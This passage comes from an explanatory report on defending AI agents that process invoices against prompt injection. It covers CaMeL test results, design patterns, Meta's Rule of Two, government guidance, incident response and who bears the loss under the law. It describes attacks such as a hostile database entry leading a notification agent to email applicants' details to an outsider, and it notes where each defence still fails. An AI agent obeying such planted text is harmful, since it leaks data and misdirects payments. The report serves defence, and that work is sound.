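Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which one agent receives the request and assigns parts of it to others. They divided AgentDojo's tools among the agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when every agent used it. On GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The researchers say this may reflect the limits of the fixed attacks rather than immunity.

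On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. If this pattern continues, the drop will shrink as models improve.

These tests ran without any data rules like the one on payments, so they measure how well CaMeL stops text from changing an agent's plan, not how well it stops a false account number. Adding such rules would block more attacks, but probably more legitimate work too.

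In every attack that still succeeded, one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another, which took the text as a request from its user. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a hostile entry in a database of job applicants led a notification agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider, even though all three agents involved used CaMeL. The food producer's reading and paying agents could have the same weakness.

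The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and software prevents any tool's output from entering the instructions. No attack succeeded against it. It reduced task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

A simplified version of CaMeL may give little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a gate that kept CaMeL's principle but controlled only the commands an agent could run, along with another kind of privilege control. In nine of ten comparisons across five models, the defended agent's margin of error overlapped with the undefended agent's. The result applies only to those adaptations, but it is a reason to test any product advertised as working like CaMeL.

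### Six design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is an elaborate example of a general principle. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle. The table's examples of how the food producer could use them are inferences.

| Pattern | Possible use at the food producer | What hostile text could still do |
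|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent turns a supplier's question into one of a few fixed actions, and never reads the result | Lead it to choose the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before it opens the submission | Change the contents of an action, such as an amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate reader examines each invoice and returns only a fixed type of answer | Falsify the answer about its own invoice |
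| Dual LLM | The planner handles the reader's answers without seeing them | Supply a false value |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Supply a false value, unless a data rule blocks it |
| Context minimisation | The agent turns a question into a database search, then deletes the question before it writes a reply | Influence the search |

Map-reduce suits a department that processes many invoices, because one poisoned invoice cannot affect how the agent reads the others. The action selector suits routine questions about late payments. None of the patterns ensures that a supplier's statement is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. They illustrate the patterns with ten case studies but do not measure attacks.

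Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply and needs no special software. An agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it reads untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise it.

A receiving agent that reads suppliers' comments, looks up their accounts and schedules payments has all three. The food producer could let the agent read and compare but require a person to release the payment. Or it could keep suppliers' text away from the agent that pays and give that agent only typed fields.

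The rule concerns the most serious consequences. Meta warns that an agent can satisfy it and still give false answers. Meta treats this as a lesser harm, but a false report that a food-safety certificate is in order could seriously harm the food producer.

### What governments advise

David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model. He also endorses a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, while the food producer's agent read a comment from the parts maker, it could do only what the parts maker can do through the portal, so a second hijack would gain the attacker almost nothing. The agent also could not approve an invoice in that session, so software or staff working from other records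 would have to approve it.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, including the NCSC, is stricter about where companies should use agents. It limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and advises against any high-impact action without prior human approval. Taken literally, this would let the food producer's agent sort invoices and draft queries, but not pay suppliers or change their bank details.

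The agencies also advise classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is especially useful here because the food producer can lift a mistaken hold on an invoice in a minute but may never recover a bank transfer. The producer could therefore let its agent stop payments but not release them.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests requiring several agents to agree before an action of moderate risk goes ahead. The same text could easily mislead two agents that run on the same model and read the same submission. A second agent would be more useful if it checked the proposed action against the order without ever seeing the submission.

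### What a human approver needs to see

Human approval gives little protection if the approver sees only the agent's summary. The hostile text may have fooled the agent, which may then repeat a forged comment as a reason to approve, as the commercial coding agents did.

Showing a reviewer the original document helps only if the screen includes everything the model received. Chang and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't object to text the display hides, and may not understand visible text that is encoded or in another language.

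Consent fatigue is a risk here too, and Meta says its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research in which lay users often relied too heavily on a computer's suggestions, while experts often ignored useful ones. They suggest that tracking where data came from could make human review more effective.

Ordinary software should therefore build the approval screen from the food producer's records. For an invoice, it could show the submitted amount beside the amount due, with the source of each. For a new bank account, it could show the old and new numbers, who requested the change, and which employee phoned the supplier. The approver could then decide without reading the agent's explanation.

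The number of decisions also has to stay manageable. If the food producer required approval only for its 20 changes of bank details and 100 largest payments each month, an employee would make about six decisions a working day instead of 475.

### The three payloads, check by check

Matching invoices and restricting the agent do not stop harmful files, so those need a separate safeguard. If sanitising fails, the food producer depends on staff opening attachments with macros and scripts turned off, in a viewer that has no access to the company's finance systems.

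The table follows the parts maker's three possible payloads through the main checks, starting at the portal. Its entries are inferred from how each check works and are supported by test results where those exist.

| Check | False business data | File with active content | Text aimed at the receiving agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal permissions | Stop a bank change if the login can't make one | Stop file types the login can't upload | Little effect |
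| Fixed forms | Stop only badly formatted data | Stop it if the form accepts no files | Stop it in fields with fixed choices, but not in free text |
| File sanitising | No effect | Usually removes the active content | Removes some hidden text |
| Three-way match | Stops an invoice with no matching order or delivery | No effect | Stops an unmatched payment that the agent requests |
| Call to a known number | Stops a false bank account if the supplier checks it properly | No effect | Stops a false bank account that the agent tries to enter |
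| Reader with typed fields | No effect | No effect | Stops commands, but not false answers |
| CaMeL with a payment rule | Stops payment to an account named in the submission | No effect | Stops new actions, but not every false value or steered choice |
| Payment system's own rules | Stop payments that break a rule | No effect | Stop payments that break a rule |
| Isolated viewer | No effect | Limits the damage if the content runs | No effect |
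| Human approval | Helps if the screen shows independent records | Little effect | Helps if the screen doesn't rely on the agent's summary |
| No certain stop | A small overcharge within the tolerance, or a forged certificate | A file that exploits an unknown flaw in the sanitiser or viewer | A false verdict that the company can't compare with another record |

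## How would the two companies find out, and who bears the loss?

A harmful submission that gets past these checks could go unnoticed for weeks, because each company holds only part of the evidence. The parts maker has the poisoned invoice and its agent's log, which shows a routine filing. The food producer has the submission and the login record, and sees at most an odd comment or a request to change a bank account. If the companies work out what happened, they still have to settle who pays for the loss. American courts have decided several similar disputes about hacked email, but apparently none about a hijacked AI agent.

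In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues write that each organisation sees a spreading attack as a "small local anomaly". They cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one account. Noticing the duplicates requires a view of the whole network, which the owner of an agent that read one of them doesn't have. The food producer likewise can't see what the parts maker's agent filed in 29 other portals.

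### How the attack would come to light

The most likely first sign is a missing payment. If the attacker changes the parts maker's bank account, the food producer's payments stop arriving, and eventually someone at the parts maker asks why, though that can take months. If the food producer pays $40,000 a month, each month of delay costs another $40,000. In the Sixth Circuit's *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (2025), a concrete company mailed two checks to an impostor who had posed as its business partner. The companies discovered the fraud only when an employee dropped off a holiday gift and the partner's bookkeeper mentioned that the partner hadn't been paid in six months.

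Other payloads may leave no discrepancy in anyone's accounts. A forged safety certificate might be discovered only when a part fails, and hostile text might leave a trace only in the receiving agent's log.

The food producer could shorten the delay by sending a named person at the parts maker a monthly list of everything filed under the parts maker's login. That person could compare the list with the company's own sales and bank details. The list should not go to the mailbox the agent reads.

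### Joining the two sets of records

Reid and colleagues explain that neither organisation can normally inspect the other's agent, settings or logs. This can produce a broken attribution chain, in which nobody can join the separate records into one account of what happened.

The damage is also hard to undo, because a company can't by itself reverse an action that has reached another organisation. The parts maker can correct its own accounts in a minute, but it needs the food producer's cooperation to withdraw a false invoice and may need a court to recover a payment.

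The report analyzes risks but does not test remedies, and it mostly concerns agents that deal with each other directly. Some of its remedies are for the company that runs an agent, some are for the partners to put in a contract, and others are for whoever runs the shared infrastructure. The table applies some of them to the running example.

| Remedy | Who would have to act | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
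| Tracing the origin of data across handoffs | The portal operator and the parts maker | Show that a submission drew on an outsider's document |
| Signed, tamper-evident logs | Both companies and the portal operator | Connect the invoice, the agent's steps and the submission |
| Joint testing | Both companies by contract, on a shared test site | See whether harmless planted text reaches the portal |
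| Clearance periods | The portal operator | Give staff time to cancel a transaction |
| Shared incident reports and a joint response plan | Both companies by contract | Warn other partners quickly |

With tracing, labels like CaMeL's would pass from one company to the other. The parts maker's ordinary software would have to attach them, because a hijacked agent could falsify them. The labels would be of little use if the same agent reads 400 invoices and also files the company's own invoices, since outside text could have influenced everything it submits. Tracing would be more useful if a separate agent did the filing.

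Signing a log doesn't make it true. It commits the company to one version, which the company can't quietly change once a dispute begins.

In a joint test, the parts maker would give its agent a harmless planted invoice, and both companies would check what arrived. A company can simulate its partner's agents instead, but Reid and colleagues caution that this requires assumptions about how the partner built them. The parts maker is unlikely to arrange 30 joint tests, so a portal software firm with many customers could help more by offering them all one shared test site. Incompatible standards among agent vendors could limit such shared tools.

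### The response, in order

The companies have to act before they fully understand the attack. The order of steps given here is inferred from how the attack works, but cases about hacked email show what can go wrong when companies skip one.

The food producer should first suspend the parts maker's login and end any open sessions. The parts maker should stop the agent rather than only change the password, because a password vault would give the hijacked agent the new one. Changing a password was also not enough in the Sixth Circuit case *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018). A hacker had entered the email account of a sales manager at Beau Townsend, a car dealer, and set up rules that hid and forwarded some of his messages. After another dealer reported suspicious payment instructions, the IT manager told the sales manager to change his password but didn't find the rules until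 days later.

The food producer should next hold all payments, including scheduled ones, that depend on the parts maker's recent submissions, and ask its bank to recall any already sent. The hacker in the Beau Townsend case quickly emptied the account that received the money.

Whichever company notices first should phone the other on a number already on file. The Sixth Circuit describes an earlier case, *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), in which a lawyer learned that someone had tried to divert his client's $63,000 settlement but didn't warn the law firm on the other side. Two days later that firm received false instructions and followed them, and the *Bile* court made the lawyer's client bear the loss. Taft's *Five Steps To Protect Your Business From Spoofed Email Fraud* concludes that payees must promptly tell payers about a breached email account.

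Both companies should preserve their records before they clean anything up. The parts maker needs a full record of what the model read and did, and the original invoice file, because a printout would lose any hidden text. The food producer needs the submission, the login times and its own agent's log.

The parts maker should then search the other 29 portals for anything its agent filed after the poisoned invoice arrived. The food producer should search its other suppliers' submissions for the same text, file or bank account. In the Beau Townsend case, the dealer that raised the alarm was itself a target, with about $220,000 at stake.

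Restoring access comes last. Before that, the parts maker should remove hostile text from the agent's memory and its supplier records, then test the saved invoice on an isolated copy of the agent. The food producer could then restore the login with narrower permissions, and a person at the parts maker could approve each filing for the first month. Until the login is restored, staff can file genuine invoices by hand.

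### When the law requires a report

The European Union's NIS2 directive requires "essential and important" organisations to report significant cybersecurity incidents to a national authority or response team. It generally covers medium-sized and large companies in sectors that include food production and some manufacturing, so it could apply to both companies if they operated in the EU.

An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. A single false $900 invoice would probably not qualify, but a hijacked agent with logins to 30 customers might, even if it had done little harm so far.

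The deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the significant incident. If that happens at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due within a month of that notification. The early warning only has to indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries, so the organisation can send it before the two companies combine their records. Under the directive, notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability.

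NIS2 doesn't clearly require the two companies to tell each other. An organisation must, where appropriate, notify the recipients of its services if an incident is likely to affect those services. The food producer might count as a recipient because it is the parts maker's customer, but the parts maker, as a supplier, would not ordinarily receive services from the food producer. Their contract could require each to phone the other within a day.

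If the attack exposes personal data, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may also require a report, normally within 72 hours. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, a proposed reform would extend the deadline to 96 hours, require reports only for high-risk breaches and create a single entry point for several kinds of report. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that member states were still negotiating the text in May 2026.

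### How US courts have divided similar losses

The closest disputes involve buyers that paid a criminal after receiving false instructions from a supplier's real email address. In one case, Don Hinds Ford collected 20 vehicles from another dealer, Beau Townsend Ford, but wired the $736,225 payment to a hacker. The trial judge found both dealers careless but ordered Don Hinds to pay again, because Beau Townsend had never received the money. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It held that the loss should fall on the party best placed to prevent the fraud, and ordered a trial to decide how much each dealer was to blame.

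The court drew partly on the impostor rule, which US commercial law applies to checks. Someone who pays an impostor in good faith is generally protected, except to the extent that their own lack of ordinary care contributed to the loss.

It also considered agency law, under which a company may be liable for the acts of someone it carelessly allowed to look like its representative. In one old Ohio case, a company left its parking lot unstaffed for a day, and a boy posed as the attendant and crashed a customer's car. The court held that the company could be liable, although later Ohio decisions have applied the idea inconsistently. The idea arguably fits a hijacked agent better than it fit the boy, because the parts maker had authorised the agent to use the portal.

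Payers have lost most of the decided cases. In *Yangtze RR Fasteners Internatl. USA, Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork, Inc* (2026), the Ohio Court of Appeals reviewed several of them, including two from 2020 in which courts in Nevada and West Virginia faulted payers for not verifying instructions.

| Case | Amount in dispute | Who bore the loss | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arrow Truck Sales* (2015) | $570,000 | Payer | Did not call after receiving conflicting instructions |
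| *Bile* (2016) | $63,000 | Payee | Its lawyer gave no warning of an earlier attempt |
| *Beau Townsend* (2018) | $736,225 | Left for trial | Each side had evidence of the other's fault |
| *Schultz* (2025) | $267,658.50 | Payer | Did not call about a new payee in a new state |
| *Yangtze* (2026) | $40,000 | Payer, on appeal | Did not call about an unfamiliar payee and bank |

In *Yangtze*, the supplier was in Maryland and had done business with the customer for nearly two decades. The false instructions came from the supplier's real email address, which more than one person could access. The trial judge ruled for the customer. The Ohio Court of Appeals concluded that even if lax security had created the opportunity, the customer should at least have called before paying a stranger's account in New Mexico. The court did not decide whether Ohio should adopt the "best position" rule, because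 the supplier had not challenged it.

These decisions suggest that a food producer that paid a new account without calling would probably have to pay the parts maker again. They are less useful for predicting who would bear the loss from other payloads, because each concerned money one side already owed the other. If hostile text or a malicious file damaged the food producer's systems, the producer might have to sue for negligence, and such claims can fail. Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Firm Escapes Negligence Lawsuit Over Fraudster Theft* (2025) reports that a client lost its case against accountants who had sent more than $100,000 of its money to a fraudster, because the accountants owed it no general duty of care.

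*Schultz* also shows how much depends on the records. The trial judge criticised the payee's Yahoo email account and shared passwords, but the payee bore none of the loss because nobody proved that these had let the impostor in. A parts maker that keeps the poisoned invoice and its agent's log may be preserving proof of its own fault, so the food producer should require it by contract to keep both.

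The thief's bank is unlikely to cover the loss. In one case, a company redirected more than $550,000 in payments to an account whose name and number did not match (Orrick, 2025). A trial court awarded the company the money, but an appeals court reversed the decision. *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* (Hardy, Phillips et al., 2025) explains that the bank is liable only if it actually knew of the mismatch, not if it merely should have known.

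### Contracts and insurance

A contract can settle much of this in advance. The Sixth Circuit notes that a party bears the risk of a mistake if the agreement assigns it that risk. Terms for online accounts commonly make the account holder responsible for activity under its login, and a portal's terms could expressly cover activity by AI agents. None of the decisions above tested such a clause. Reid and colleagues recommend that agreements also specify arbitrators, the evidence they will accept, and a cancellation period for high-value commitments.

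The parts maker may struggle to pass its loss on to the firm behind its agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites a major AI provider's terms, under which the business customer is "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Whether insurance covers the loss depends on the policy's wording. *Sixth Circuit Finds Insurer Obligated to Cover Loss from Fraudulent Email Scheme* describes a 2018 ruling that computer-fraud insurance covered a manufacturer's loss when it wired money after receiving false emails in a vendor's name. Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds That Fraudulent Hacker Directed Employee Transfers Not Covered* describes a case in which a policy exclusion barred coverage of a $4 million claim after hackers used an executive's email account to order transfers.

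A policy may also cap the insurer's payment. ENR's *Dual Email and Telephone Fraud Diverted $870,000 in Payments* reports a limit of $250,000 for all such losses in the policy period. Property Insurance Coverage Law (2026) describes a case in which Blue Compass RV paid a fraudster $1.25 million after a false change to its contractor's bank details. A $250,000 cap would cover a fifth of that loss.

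In all of these claims, criminals deceived people. The food producer should ask its insurer whether the policy also applies when software accepts a false submission from a genuine login. The parts maker should ask its own insurer whether it is covered for harm its agent does to a customer.

### Rulings and laws on AI agents

Courts have only begun to consider harm by AI agents, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes responsibility as still "wide open". *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a suit against OpenAI over attacks by its own agents. A ruling in that case might not help the food producer, because no outsider is known to have hijacked those agents.

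The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law on unauthorised access, also fits poorly. It requires intent, and The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites law firms that say no court has decided how to judge intent when a program causes an intrusion. The parts maker would have intended no harm, and its agent would have used a valid login. In August 2026, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a claim under this law against Perplexity, whose agents had accessed customers' Amazon accounts on their behalf.

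Two senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill would expose both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something. The bill is not law, and filing a false invoice through a valid login might not count as hacking.

### Should the account holder answer for its agent?

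The parts maker chose the agent, gave it the login and benefits from its work. Only the parts maker can separate the agent's jobs or limit its access, and it would have less reason to pay for either if its customers bore the losses. A German court reasoned similarly in June 2026 when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as part of Google's business and rejected the defence that users could check for themselves. The case is only an analogy, since it concerned published statements, not a hijacked agent.

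The main argument for placing the loss on the party best placed to check is that checking is easier than preventing the attack. A 15-minute call can catch a false bank account, while no known measure reliably stops prompt injection. If the parts maker always had to pay, the food producer would have less reason to call. The food producer also decides what its own receiving agent may do, which largely determines how much harm hostile text can cause. But companies can't easily predict who a court will consider best placed. In *Yangtze*, two courts reached opposite conclusions from the same emails.

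The impostor rule suggests a reasonable compromise, making the parts maker responsible for what its agent submits except to the extent that the food producer skipped an ordinary check that would have prevented the loss. The food producer would bear most or all of the loss if it paid a new account without calling to confirm it, while the parts maker would bear the loss from a forged certificate that no ordinary check could catch. The loss is harder to assign when hostile text hijacks the receiving agent, because both companies let an AI agent act on a stranger's words. A court would probably have to divide that loss between them.
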